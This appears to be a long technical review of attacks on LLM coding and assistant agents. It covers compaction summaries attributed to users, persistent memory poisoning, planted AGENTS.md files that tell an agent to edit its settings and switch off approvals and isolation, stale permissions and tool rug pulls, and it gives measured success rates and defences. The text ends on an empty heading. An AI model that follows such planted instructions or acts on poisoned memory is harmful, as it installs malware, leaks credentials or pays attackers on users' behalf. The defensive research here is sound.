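Even when software keeps senders separate during summarisation, it may attribute the finished summary to the user. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex. Every time, the software put the summary back into the conversation as a user message. Any program that reads the latest user message to learn what the user wants will then read text that a model wrote, possibly based on hostile sources.

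Two recent OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5, wrote the summaries. They flagged hostile instructions in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's details, but they rarely flagged false information that contained no instruction.

In one test, the user told the agent the landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. The notice, written by an attacker, stated a different account number as plain fact. After compaction summarized the session, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Progent, a program that works out from the user's request which actions to allow, allowed payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases when it read the summary, but never when it read only the user's own words. With the permissions Progent derived from the summary, an agent running GPT-5.4 mini paid the attacker in 33 of 80 test sessions.

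Progent normally sets its permissions once, at the start of a session. The researchers changed Progent to set them again for each request, because otherwise the agent could finish few later tasks. The attack through the summary depends on this change.

A better summary wouldn't fully solve the problem. Let p_L be the probability that a program allows an action based on a genuine record, and p_A the probability that it does so when an attacker wrote the record. Fei and colleagues prove that if the program sees only text, with no separate evidence of who wrote it, then

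p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)

The right-hand side is the total variation distance, which measures how well anyone could tell the two kinds of text apart. It is 1 if they never look alike and 0 if they are indistinguishable. A model can learn to flag an instruction such as "send the money here" because it stands out in a landlord's notice, but a false account number in the usual format doesn't stand out. If the attacker's notice looks exactly like a genuine one, the program must either accept both equally often or rely on something other than the text.

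## Poisoned memory and files that carry over to later sessions

Memory poisoning is context poisoning that persists after the chat is closed, because the agent's software saves the poisoned content and loads it into later conversations. The attacker has to reach the agent only once, and the harm can come weeks later, when the page or email that caused it is no longer in the context.

A session here is one conversation that begins with a fresh context. An agent can carry text from one session to later ones in two main ways. A memory system saves selected information after one session and looks up what seems relevant in the next. Instruction and configuration files stay on the user's disk, and the agent loads them in full each time it starts.

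### From a web page in session 1 to an invoice in session 5

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, describe memory as a cycle of two operations. After session t, the memory system updates its store:

M_t = U(M_(t−1), τ_t)

M_t is the content of the memory after session t, and τ_t is the record of that session, with the user's request, the agent's tool calls, their results and the final answer. U stands for whatever the system does to turn this record into memories, such as extracting facts or merging notes. Before each session, the system searches the store:

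c_t = ρ(M_(t−1), x_t)

Here x_t is the user's new request, ρ is the search method and c_t is the text it finds. The host puts c_t in the context with the request.

Suppose Alice runs a small business, and an attacker has added a line to a web page that reviews accounting software. The line is worded like a user's preference for sending copies of all invoices to a certain address.

1. In session 1, Alice asks her agent to compare accounting programs. The agent opens the page, so the line becomes part of τ_1.
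2. After the session, U picks out what looks worth keeping. M_1 now contains a record that Alice wants a copy of every invoice sent to that address.
3. In sessions 2, 3 and 4, Alice asks about a flight, a birthday present and a rental contract. The search doesn't return the record, and the agent behaves normally.
4. In session 5, she asks the agent to send an invoice to a customer. This time the request matches the record, so c_5 contains it.
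5. The agent sends the invoice to the customer and a copy to the attacker.
6. After session 5, U runs again. M_5 may now also contain a note that Alice's last invoice went to both addresses.

The second record makes the false preference look like established practice, and this record remains if Alice deletes only the first. Yang and colleagues call the survival of the original record "persistence" and the appearance of new poisoned records "propagation". They found both in all five memory systems they tested.

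### Three steps that can each fail

The memory system has to store the false record, a later session has to retrieve it, and the model has to act on it. The chance that the attack works in a given later session is therefore

p = p_write × p_retrieve × p_act

where each factor is the chance that a step succeeds if the earlier steps did.

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured the three steps separately in *Hidden in Memory*. They call their attack sleeper memory poisoning because the false record does nothing until a related request comes up. The attacker controls a document, web page or email that the user gives the assistant, but can't directly read or change the memory and takes no part in the later conversation.

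The researchers tested six models. In one set-up, a separate program called a memory manager selected what to save and retrieve. The table shows results for two of the models in that set-up when the false memories were meant to change the agent's actions and the later requests were on a related topic.

| Model | Written | Retrieved once written | Acted on once retrieved | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
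| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.5% | 94% | 60% | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 82.5% | 95% | 80% | 62.7% |

The products are close to the lowest and highest rates that the researchers report for complete attacks of this kind, 3.0% and 66.0%. The two models differ by a third in the last step but by a factor of 20 over the whole attack, almost entirely because Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely led to a false record in the first place.

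A paper that measures only writing therefore can't be ranked against one that measures only acting. The summary of *Hidden in Memory* gives a writing rate of up to 99.8% and an acting rate of 60% to 89%, but neither rate is the chance that a complete attack succeeds.

### Getting a false record into memory

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, distinguish four ways in which agents come to write to memory:

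- The agent reads an explicit instruction to remember something.
- A standing policy in its system prompt tells it to save whatever seems relevant.
- Compaction writes a summary of the session to memory.
- The agent turns a task it has completed into a reusable procedure, often called a skill.

Only the first requires the attacker to write a command. Under a standing policy, a false fact that looks useful can be enough. A poisoned skill may be the hardest to remove, because some agents revise their skills after each use and treat every step that ran without an error as validated. Later steps can then depend on the hostile one.

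In the sleeper experiments, false preferences and beliefs were stored more often when the model itself saved memories through a tool than when the separate memory manager did. The rates were 99.8% of tests versus 75.0% for GPT-5.5, 95.0% versus 78.8% for Kimi K2.6, and 64.2% versus 13.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

These figures are for an attacker who has refined the wording through repeated attempts. One model proposed wordings, a second criticised those that failed, and the researchers kept the best. An older attack, which put the false memory in a made-up user review, worked on GPT-5.5 in only 4.2% of the same tests.

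Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks by hand on each of three public chat websites. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 cases, and Kimi stored it in 22. These results show that finished products save such memories, but they aren't general success rates because the researchers had picked attacks that had already succeeded.

The format and wording of a malicious instruction also affect whether it reaches an agent's memory. Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026), in *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, hid a rule in a quiz question that the user gave to the agent. They tested Claude Code and OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer, with DeepSeek and Qwen models rather than Claude. On Claude Code, the rule reached memory in 91.4% of tests when the question was plain text, 61.9% when it was a PDF and 47.5% when it was an image. The researchers suggest the rates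 differ because PDFs and images need an extra tool call, after which the agent is more likely to treat the content as untrusted.

In a separate comparison on Claude Code, a rule phrased as the user's own request got into memory 83.0% of the time, compared with 48.1% for an impersonal version. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models judge who wrote a text by its style. But on OpenClaw, the phrasing made almost no difference.

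### Getting it retrieved and acted on

Most memory systems search by topic, so a false record about invoices comes up mainly when the user mentions invoices. In the sleeper experiments, the memory manager retrieved the false record for 90% to 98% of related requests but 3% to 18% of unrelated ones. An attacker can make retrieval more likely by rewording the record to resemble the requests they expect the user to make.

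Yang and colleagues compared five memory systems, all with the model GPT-5.6 Luna. The attacker could only add text to one tool result in one session. The agent then worked through a series of ordinary tasks, each in a new session. The table covers 93 such series, each within a single field, such as banking or travel.

| Memory system | Written (share of series) | Retrieved (share of later sessions) | Acted on once retrieved | Acted on (share of all later sessions) | The same, after the attacker improved the text |
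|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 23.4% | 21.0% | 44.0% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 23.7% | 20.4% | 29.8% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 23.6% | 15.3% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 13.9% | 7.9% | 21.0% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 23.2% | 7.8% | 9.3% |

Mem0 and Graphiti had almost the same overall rate for different reasons. Mem0 uses a model to extract facts from each session, and this step often dropped the hostile text. When it did store the text, Mem0 retrieved it in roughly 93% of later sessions. Graphiti stored the text nearly every time but retrieved it in only about a third of later sessions, because its search returns short facts about how things are related, which often left out the instruction.

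The last column shows the results after a second model revised the hostile text over several rounds. For Letta, the revision mainly affected the last step, raising the share of cases in which the agent acted on the retrieved text from 24% to 64%. Graphiti's rate hardly rose, because better wording has little effect when the search rarely returns the text.

Most of these series started with an empty memory, which favours the attacker. In another test, the researchers first filled the memory with about 50 harmless conversations and mixed tasks from all four fields. Letta had been among the most vulnerable systems, but in this test it never acted on the hostile text. With Memora, the agent acted on it in only 5.3% of later sessions, but at least once in 45.2% of the series, which averaged about 22 sessions. A low rate per session can still mean the attack eventually reaches many users.

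False records can also keep affecting an agent after it has done other tasks. Huang and colleagues had the agent complete five harmless tasks between the poisoning and the request that triggered the rule. On Claude Code, a rule about calendar invitations worked 93.3% of the time after these tasks, compared with 96.7% straight after the poisoning. On OpenClaw, the success rate of a rule about email fell from 36.7% to 10.0%.

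### What each published rate is a share of

Papers on memory poisoning use similar names for different measurements. Dash and colleagues use "attack success rate" for the share of tests in which the agent wrote the false record, and "retrieval success rate" for the share of those records that later changed its behaviour.

Huang and colleagues report that the rule reached memory in 73.7% of tests on OpenClaw and 66.9% on Claude Code, and that the later attack succeeded in 55.5% and 81.7% of all later-session trials, respectively. On Claude Code, 81.7% of attempts can't have led to an attack through memory if only 66.9% put the rule there, so the later trials must have started from memories that already contained it. If so, the complete attack would succeed in about 41% of attempts on OpenClaw (0.737 × 0.555) and 55% on Claude Code (0.669 × 0.817).

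The fifth study in the table is Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, who tested ten models on 1,227 cases.

| Study | What it tested | Written | Acted on later | What the later rate is a share of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulipaka and colleagues | Six models, memories about actions, related requests | 5.5–82.5% | 60–89% | Sessions with the false record in the context |
| Huang and colleagues | OpenClaw; Claude Code | 73.7%; 66.9% | 55.5%; 81.7% | Apparently, sessions with the rule already in memory |
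| Dash and colleagues | OpenClaw; Hermes | 34.3%; 66.7% | 17.4%; 64.7% | Tests in which the agent wrote the record |
| Gao and colleagues | Ten models | Not separate | 62.6% | All poisoned cases |
| Yang and colleagues | Five memory systems, first version of the text | 60.8–98.9% | 7.8–21.0% | All later sessions, related or not |

The reported rates at which agents acted on poisoned memory range from 7.8% to 89%, but comparing them reveals almost nothing about which system is safer. Even within one study, the choice of measure can reverse a ranking. Graphiti did worse than Letta by the share of series with at least one successful attack (24.7% against 16.7%), but better by the share of later sessions in which an attack succeeded (7.8% against 15.3%).

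### Records that look harmless when saved

Gao and colleagues divide attacks into three levels by how visible the harm is when the system saves the record. The attacker can deliver the attack through a tool result, a message from another agent or the user's input.

- At level 1, a single record is openly false. It might state that the company's upload server has moved to an address that belongs to the attacker.
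- At level 2, the attacker spreads the claim over several records. One mentions that there are two servers, another that the new one is faster, and a third gives its address. The agent goes wrong only when it retrieves them together.
- At level 3, a record applies only in a certain situation, such as when the agent prepares the month-end report.

Without defences, the attacks changed the agent's behaviour in 45.4% of cases at level 1, 51.7% at level 2 and 76.7% at level 3. Splitting the claim has a drawback for the attacker, because the search may return only some of the pieces.

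The models ranged from small open ones to GPT-5, and the stronger models weren't safer. GPT-5 had the highest rate, 66.9%, and the older GPT-4o had the lowest, 54.7%.

### Warnings in the prompt

The simplest defence is to tell the model not to save memories when outside documents instruct it to. In the sleeper experiments, a plain warning did little to protect GPT-5.5, which still stored false preferences in 94.6% of tests. An automatically refined warning reduced this to 1.2%. When the attacker then adapted the hostile text to the refined warning, the rate rose to 15.2%, and for Kimi K2.6 it rose from 6.2% to 64.6%. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the refined warning stopped every attack, including the adapted ones.

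Huang and colleagues placed a reminder before and after the user's request, telling the agent to ask for confirmation before saving rules from outside sources and before disclosing information because of a stored rule. In the calendar tests on Claude Code, the instruction about saving cut the share of rules that got into memory from 83.3% to 6.7% for PDFs, but only from 96.7% to 84.4% for plain text.

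The second part had almost no effect. Once the rule was in memory, the attack succeeded 96.7% of the time on Claude Code with or without the reminder, and on OpenClaw the rate fell by about one percentage point. This is probably because the stored rule looks like the user's own preference, so the model doesn't ask about it. Adding a warning after the poisoning therefore does not replace finding and deleting the record and any copies.

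### Filters at writing and checks at retrieval

A filter outside the model can examine each record before the system saves it, and another check can give less weight to doubtful records when the system retrieves them. Gao and colleagues tested both on ten models. The figures are the average shares of cases in which the poisoned memory changed the agent's behaviour.

| Defence | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | All |
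|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% | 62.6% |
| At writing: check consistency with existing memory | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 20.1% |
| At writing: have a model judge the record | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% | 17.8% |
| At retrieval: favour reliable sources | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% | 52.4% |
| Filters at both stages | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% | 10.7% |

The consistency check stopped about nine in ten level 1 attacks but little more than half of level 2 attacks, because each piece of a level 2 attack is plausible on its own. The retrieval check was most useful against split attacks. It can work without identifying the whole claim as false, since dropping one piece may be enough to stop the attack.

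The combination worked best and barely reduced accuracy on ordinary tasks, from 94.4% to 93.8%. But about one in nine attacks still succeeded, even though the attack texts were fixed. The sleeper experiments suggest that an attacker who could adapt to the filters would succeed more often.

Detectors built for prompt injection have a similar weakness. PromptArmor, the best of the four that Dash and colleagues tested, flagged 67.7% of the poisoned inputs and 1% of the harmless ones. It caught 84.4% of attacks that used commands or other visible signals, such as repetition, but only 42.5% of those that presented a false fact, precedent or procedure. Adapting it to memory attacks didn't help.

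Fei and colleagues proved a limit on text-only checks of summaries. The same limit applies to memories, so a more sensitive detector can't fully solve this problem. Dash and colleagues therefore recommend recording where each memory came from, so that software can restrict how the agent uses it.

### Why useful memory is easier to poison

Memory is more useful when an agent saves freely and recalls without being asked, but both behaviors also help an attacker. Dash and colleagues compared OpenClaw with Hermes, an agent that saves much more readily. Hermes also puts its saved memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw's model has to call a search tool to retrieve it.

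Both agents ran the same model, GPT-OSS-120B. Hermes saved the false record about twice as often as OpenClaw and acted on what it had saved nearly four times as often. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an estimated overall success rate of about 5% against OpenClaw and 43% against Hermes. The agents differed most in how often they saved false facts phrased as ordinary company policy, which OpenClaw did in 8.3% of tests and Hermes in 64.5%.

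Dash and colleagues conclude that the design choices that improve an agent's performance on long tasks also make it easier to poison. Their experiment supports the claim about poisoning better than the claim about performance, because they measured attacks and not how much the memory helped. The two agents also differ in ways other than their memory policies.

In their tests with an already full memory, Yang and colleagues also asked questions about the earlier harmless conversations. A-MEM and Memora answered best, with 76.9% and 75.0% correct, but they also acted on the poison most often. The other three systems answered between 64.4% and 70.2% correctly and acted on it less often. This pattern is to be expected, because a search that reliably finds true preferences will also find false ones, but five systems are too few to establish a rule.

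An agent that saves less can still be useful. A policy could let it save what the user states directly and require confirmation for anything that came from a document. The user would lose some convenience but keep most of the memories they had asked for.

### Instruction files that agents load at every start

Coding agents read instruction files from the folder where the user starts them. These files typically explain how to test a project and which tools to use. Codex, Cursor and other agents share the `AGENTS.md` format, according to KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026). Since September, Claude Code has also read `AGENTS.md` if the folder has no `CLAUDE.md`, its own format.

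In the earlier formula, p_retrieve is 1 for every session that starts in that folder, because the agent loads the file without searching. The model also treats the file's contents as instructions, which raises p_act. The attacker's main difficulty is getting the file onto the disk or changing one already there.

According to *Indirect AGENTS.md Injection* (2026), researchers at NVIDIA showed in April that a compromised third-party software component can write an `AGENTS.md` file while the user builds a project. Every later Codex session in that project then follows the file's instructions.

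An attacker can also change a file in a shared project. Some agents ask whether the user trusts a folder, but Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* points out that in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, one approval also covers every later change to the folder's files.

Configuration files can be even more dangerous. They specify which tool servers the agent's software starts and which commands it runs at the beginning of a session. The software applies these settings itself, so a hostile command may run without the model having a chance to refuse it.

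### The planted file in a Downloads folder

In October 2026, the security company Forever Security reported a case that involved both kinds of file. According to the company's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, its software stopped a coding agent on a customer's computer from installing `function-color`, a known malicious JavaScript package, before any code ran. The instruction to install it came from an `AGENTS.md` file that looked like ordinary engineering notes. The file was in the customer's Downloads folder, where the agent was running, and nobody could establish how it had got there.

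To see what would have happened, the researchers gave the same file to Codex on an isolated virtual machine. David (2026), in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, describes the result:

1. The user starts Codex in the Downloads folder, and Codex reads `AGENTS.md`.
2. A section near the end tells it to add an entry to `~/.codex/config.toml`, which holds its settings for the whole computer.
3. The entry registers a tool server, presented as a set of project tools. Codex starts such servers automatically at launch.
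4. The file also tells Codex to open a second session with its approval prompts and isolation switched off.
5. Starting the server runs a hidden command that installs the malicious package.
6. Later Codex sessions load the same entry, whichever folder the user starts them in.

Deleting `AGENTS.md` after step 2 would not undo the attack, because the entry is in a different file. A user who finds a suspicious instruction file should also look for unfamiliar servers in the agent's settings. A hostile tool server could do further damage even without the package, because its tool descriptions would enter the context of every session.

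Forever reports that the attack worked in more than 90% of its tests. Most of these tests used a harmless program that opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package only once. For Claude Code, they wrote their own `CLAUDE.md`, which tried to redirect the agent's traffic to a server they controlled. This exposed the user's login token in about half of the tests.

The researchers also built a web page that saves an `AGENTS.md` file to the visitor's Downloads folder without a click. In a test by the news site BleepingComputer, which David cites, Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file without asking but showed a download notice, while Brave asked first. The page demonstrates one way a file could arrive, but it doesn't establish how this one did. The user still has to start an agent in that folder, or have one running there already.

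Forever Security estimates that about half of its customers run a coding agent in a Downloads folder. Its customers are companies, and a company may count even if only one employee does this, so the share of individual users could be much lower. Forever sells monitoring for AI agents, and nobody outside the company has checked its figures.

Forever argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows the `AGENTS.md` in its folder is working as intended. No code is faulty, but the companies could change the design so that agents ignore instruction files in folders that browsers write to, or require the user's approval, through a check outside the model's control, before anything edits their settings. Until then, David advises keeping agents out of Downloads and treating instruction files as code that is about to run.

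### Abuse outside the laboratory

The Forever case is evidence that someone wrote a working file of this kind and that it reached a real computer. In another case, a worm spread through npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages. According to *i handed claude code the keys*, a developer's blog post, the worm added a command to Claude Code's settings that ran at the start of each session. Removing the infected package did not remove the command, so it would run again the next time the user opened the project. A personal blog is a weak source, but the post names three security companies that traced the same files.

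Attackers may also manipulate an AI's memory for profit, which Microsoft's Defender security team called AI recommendation poisoning in a February 2026 report. Pulipaka and colleagues cite the report as evidence that planting recommendations in memory is practical. In their own example, a marketing page makes the assistant remember that the user prefers a certain brand of drink, and that memory then influences later shopping advice. The user loses no data and sees no strange behaviour, so such a record could stay in memory for a long time.

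Dash and colleagues also list Google's Gemini and Amazon Bedrock among systems with real-world incidents. They cite security researchers for these incidents, which may therefore be demonstrations rather than attacks on users.

In both cases that involved malicious software, the attackers used files rather than a memory system. They may have chosen files because the agent loads them every time, whatever the user asks. An advertiser can accept a less reliable method, because a false preference that surfaces in only a few conversations can still bring in sales.

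## Permissions that outlast the reason for granting them

Agents carry permissions as well as text from one session to the next. Stale authorisation is a permission that software still accepts after the facts or consent behind it have changed. For example, if Alice moves to another department, her agent may still be able to open the payroll database. Nobody has to forge a permission for this to happen, because the agent is using one that Alice was properly given.

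### Four permissions that go stale

| Permission | Who checked what, and when | What can change afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Access token | A login service checked the user's identity and consent when it issued the token | The user loses a role, withdraws consent or finishes the task |
| Server's cached decision | The server checked the caller's rights on an earlier call and saved the answer | The user's rights, or the program making the calls |
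| User's approval of a tool | The user looked at a tool or command when the host first asked | The description, the code behind it, or the files it works on |
| Consent given for an earlier client | The user agreed on a login service's page when first connecting an application | The application that receives the access |

Each permission can go stale while the others remain valid. For example, a server may correctly reject every expired token and still run a tool whose code changed after the user approved it.

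The cached decision is the least visible to users. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes servers that get access to an outside service once and then use it for every later call, whoever makes it. If Alice lets such a server use her social media account, any other program that can reach the server can post in her name without stealing a token.

### How long an agent keeps working after access ends

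Suppose an administrator removes Alice's access at 10:00 while her agent is making one call every ten seconds. The figures below are illustrative. The averages assume that the last check was equally likely to fall at any point in the interval.

| When the server checks Alice's access | Latest time the agent stops | Average delay | Most calls after 10:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only when a session opens (8 hours) | 18:00 | 4 hours | 2,880 |
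| When it receives a new token (60 minutes) | 11:00 | 30 minutes | 360 |
| When a cached decision expires (5 minutes) | 10:05 | 2.5 minutes | 30 |
| On every call | 10:00 | None | 0 |

The general rule is

t_stop ≤ t_loss + d + L

where t_loss is the moment Alice should lose access, d is the time until someone records this where the server will look, and L is the longest time the server relies on an earlier yes. The table assumes that d is zero. If the administrator doesn't get round to it until 16:00, even a server that checks every call will let the agent work for six more hours.

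Delays can also add up. If Alice's token expires at 11:00 and the server caches an approval for five minutes at 10:59, the agent can continue until 11:04. A server can prevent this by never caching an approval past the token's expiry.

Checking every call helps only if the server looks up Alice's current rights. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires a token check on every request, but that check may not include looking up her rights. Many tokens carry a signature and their own expiry time, so a server can validate them without contacting the login service. A server that does this would accept Alice's token until 11:00.

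### Refresh tokens and absent users

An access token might last 15 minutes or an hour, according to Arcade.dev, a company that builds MCP software. The login service can also issue a refresh token, which the client exchanges for new access tokens so that the user doesn't have to log in each time one expires. An Arcade.dev developer wrote MCP's guidance on refresh tokens after noticing that some clients never requested one, which meant a connection that worked one day could fail the next morning.

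In the example, the 60-minute limit therefore holds only if the login service refuses to renew Alice's token. If nobody tells the login service that she has lost access, her agent gets a new token at 11:00 and another at noon.

A stolen refresh token is more useful to a thief than a stolen access token. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires login services to replace a public client's refresh token each time it is used. Public clients are programs that can't keep a secret of their own, such as desktop programs. If a thief and the real client both present the same refresh token, the login service can tell from the second attempt that someone copied it.

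OAuth works best when the user is available to log in and consent. An agent that runs for days or overnight has nobody to ask, so it must either stop when its access token expires or hold a credential that it can renew alone. Clients can request such a credential with a scope (a named permission) called `offline_access`, but the login service decides whether to grant it.

Expiry times also don't track whether such an agent's authority is still justified. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "authorization decay" for authority that becomes excessive or unclear as work goes on. A token can outlast its task or expire in the middle of it. A call that was justified as the first step may not be justified as the fiftieth, after the user has changed the instructions and the agent has delegated parts of the work.

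An agent can also accumulate permissions during a task. Suppose Alice's agent has permission to read files and then needs to write one. The server refuses the call and names the missing scope. Under the Model Context Protocol, the client should request the new scope along with all the scopes it requested before, so that it doesn't lose any. The procedure has no step for giving up the write permission after that one file, so the agent can finish a week-long task with every permission it ever needed.

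A valid token doesn't show how much of a permission the agent has already used. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a task that allows a single purchase. The agent delegates the task to two others, each permitted to buy one item, and together they buy two. The remedy is to check that the purchase is still allowed and reserve it in one indivisible step before making it, and to record which version of the user's permission it relied on.

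### Telling servers that access has ended

The standard way to revoke an OAuth token is to tell the login service to stop honouring it. This prevents renewal but doesn't notify servers that validate tokens on their own. Two other standards address this.

With token introspection, the server sends the token to the login service to check whether it is still active. A server that does this on every call gets the result in the last row of the table, if the login service has recorded the change. This requires an extra request each time, and if the login service is down, the server has to refuse everyone or accept tokens it can't check. Many operators would cache the answer for a few minutes, which puts them back in the third row.

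With shared security signals, the login service instead messages the servers when an account closes or a session ends, and they drop the access at once. This takes less traffic, but a server that misses the message will keep accepting the token until it expires.

None of the ten standards listed in MCP's authorisation rules is devoted to revocation, introspection or shared signals, so operators have to arrange these themselves. The rules also don't cover stdio servers, which should take their credentials from the environment they run in. If one of these credentials is a key with no expiry date, it works until someone replaces it.

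### Work that continues after revocation

Revoking an agent's permissions promptly may not stop work it has already started. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that has queued a job and made a reservation with an outside provider. The controller cancels the task, revokes the token and sees the agent's process exit. But the queue has already accepted the job, so a remote worker can still turn the reservation into a purchase. Cancelling an MCP task doesn't prove that it has stopped, because cancellation is only a request.

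Zhu and Wang end the authority at its source and have every service that could still act on it install a barrier against work that depends on it. This is narrower than shutting down everything the agent touched, which could interrupt a job the same worker is doing for someone else. In their simulations, which used no real providers, two runs that only cancelled the task and one that only ended the authority at its source still accepted an action that was already scheduled. The two runs that added barriers rejected it. The method needs every service involved to cooperate, and if one can't report its state, the result is "indeterminate", not success.

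Revoking a permission can't undo actions an agent has already taken. If the agent has emailed a payroll file to someone, ending its access doesn't get the file back.

### Credentials tied to one login service

A client also has its own credentials, a client ID and sometimes a secret, which it gets by registering with a login service. These can become outdated when an MCP server switches to a different login service.

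The server tells the client which login service to use. An attacker who controlled the server could name their own login service, and a client without safeguards would send its secret there. According to the Model Context Protocol's list of changes, version 2026-07-28 therefore requires clients to store credentials under the identifier of the login service that issued them and never use them with another. When the login service changes, the client must register again, but if a developer entered the credentials by hand, it should show an error instead.

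Clients that use a web address as their ID are an exception. The Model Context Protocol registration rules let them keep the same ID after switching login services, because any login service can look up the application's details at that address. Whether or not the ID changes, the old login service may still accept refresh tokens it issued earlier, so someone has to revoke them there.

### How common long-lived access is

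*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2026) found 7,973 live servers on the public internet. Of these, 40.6% had no authentication, 30.5% used OAuth, and 29.0% used a fixed token or key. Servers without authentication have no credentials to revoke. Fixed keys often have no expiry date, and an operator who gives the same key to several people can't cut off one of them without replacing the key for everyone. The survey did not measure how long credentials lasted or how much access they gave.

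Huang and colleagues analysed the code of 6,137 MCP servers and judged 2,846 (46.4%) insecure because authorisation was missing, cached or reused between callers. That figure includes servers that never checked authorisation, so the share with stale decisions must be lower. Caching is harmless if a server has only one possible caller, as many local servers do.

Attacks that exploit old permissions are harder to find than the permissions themselves. *When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites three recent flaws that an attacker could exploit, but doesn't report that anyone did. In Gemini CLI, saved tool approvals helped make remote code execution possible. In Codex, approvals from earlier work could still apply after the agent entered an attacker's project. In Meta's assistant Muse, a local attacker could use an account token to reach whatever the user had previously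 let the assistant access.

### Tools that change after approval

In a rug pull, a tool is harmless when the user approves it and becomes malicious later. *MCP-38* lists several ways to do this. The operator can replace the description, change the code behind it, or redirect calls to another machine. An attacker can also cause a rug pull without the operator's involvement by compromising a component that the tool depends on.

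The best-known case is CVE-2025-54136 in the code editor Cursor, which researchers at the security company Check Point named MCPoison. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) found in *CVE-2025-54136* that when a project's configuration file had a new entry for an MCP server, including the command to start it, Cursor asked the user to approve the entry but saved the approval under the entry's name alone.

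1. An attacker who can edit a shared project adds an entry with a harmless command.
2. The victim opens the project in Cursor and approves the entry.
3. The attacker changes the command but keeps the name.
4. The victim downloads the latest version of the project or reopens Cursor, which runs the new command without asking.

In the researchers' demonstration, the new command gave them remote control of the victim's computer each time the victim opened the project. They reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released a fix on 29 July. Since then, Cursor has prompted users again after any change to an entry, even an added space. According to Tenable, which lists the flaw's severity as 7.2 out of 10, attackers had not used it before its disclosure.

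### Approving a digest of the definition

Software can detect such changes by saving a digest of the text the user approved. For a tool, the host computes

h_0 = H(name ‖ description ‖ input format)

when the user approves it, where H is a standard hash function such as SHA-256. Each time the host loads the tool, it computes the digest again. If the result differs from h_0, the host withholds the tool until the user has seen the change. For an entry in Cursor's file, the digest would cover the name, the command and its arguments, so step 3 would no longer work.

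A digest covers only the text that goes into it. If the approved entry starts a script called `build.sh`, an attacker can rewrite the script without changing the entry or its digest. The host could include the script in the digest, but it can't do this for a remote server because it has no access to the server's code.

Hosts could instead test whether a tool still behaves as before, but honest tools change too. In *ProbeID* (2026), researchers sent the same harmless requests to 59 real tools twice, 24 hours apart. Counting every difference would have flagged 12 tools, but only four had changed by more than their normal variation. A weather tool, for instance, is supposed to give a different answer the next day. A malicious tool could also pass the test by delaying its attack.

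Frequent harmless edits are also a problem because each one triggers another prompt. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, tracked the official MCP registry, a public list of servers, for 89 days. Within 30 days, 11.9% of entries had changed in some way, but only 3.3% had a new description. If the definitions that hosts load changed as often as whole entries, a user with 20 servers would see two or three of them change each month. That is manageable, but Bharti measured the registry's own short descriptions, not the tool lists that servers send to clients. The most active 5% of servers also accounted for 61% of the changes, so a user of one of those servers would see far more prompts.

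### Old approvals and new circumstances

An approval can become outdated even if the tool never changes. Zhang and colleagues examined how eight coding agents save approvals. Four keep rules that allow similar actions later, but they differ in what counts as similar. Goose saves the tool's name, Gemini CLI the main command, Codex the start of the full command, and OpenCode the exact command.

To see how quickly such permissions build up, the researchers collected the approvals from ordinary programming tasks and tested them on later actions that would normally need approval. After a single task, Goose allowed all of these actions without an approval prompt. After 64 tasks, Gemini CLI allowed 84% of them, Codex 12% and OpenCode 11%.

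They then ran 508 prompt injection tests, each after 64 harmless tasks. An attack succeeds only if the model attempts the harmful action, a saved approval lets it through, and the action has the intended effect:

p = p_attempt × p_allowed × p_effect

For GPT-4.1 with approvals saved by tool, this was 0.408 × 0.995 × 0.687, or 27.9%. After only one harmless task, p_allowed was 0.173 and the attack succeeded 5.3% of the time. The model attempted the harmful action about as often in both cases, so nearly all the difference came from the saved approvals.

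| What a saved approval covers | Successful attacks, four affected models |
|---|---|
| Any use of the tool | 11.4–35.1% |
| The tool within a certain scope | 1.6–11.6% |
| The same resource only | 1.2–3.9% |
| The current task only | 0% |

The other two models, Llama 3.3 and Claude Sonnet 5, were almost unaffected because they rarely attempted the harmful action. Narrower approvals helped a great deal, but some attacks still succeeded when an approval covered only the same resource, because a later task can use that resource for a different purpose. Limiting each approval to one task stopped the attacks, but the user then has to approve the same action again in the next task.

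In tests with real coding agents, Zhang and colleagues changed what an approved command would do without changing the command itself, for example by replacing a program it started. Across 55 cases in Codex, Gemini CLI and Goose, saved approvals raised the success rate by 24.9 percentage points on average. A digest of the command would not have helped in these cases. The researchers recommend also saving the facts that determined what the command would do, such as which program it runs, and asking for approval again if they change. They leave open how to identify those facts for every tool.

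### An old consent cookie and a new client

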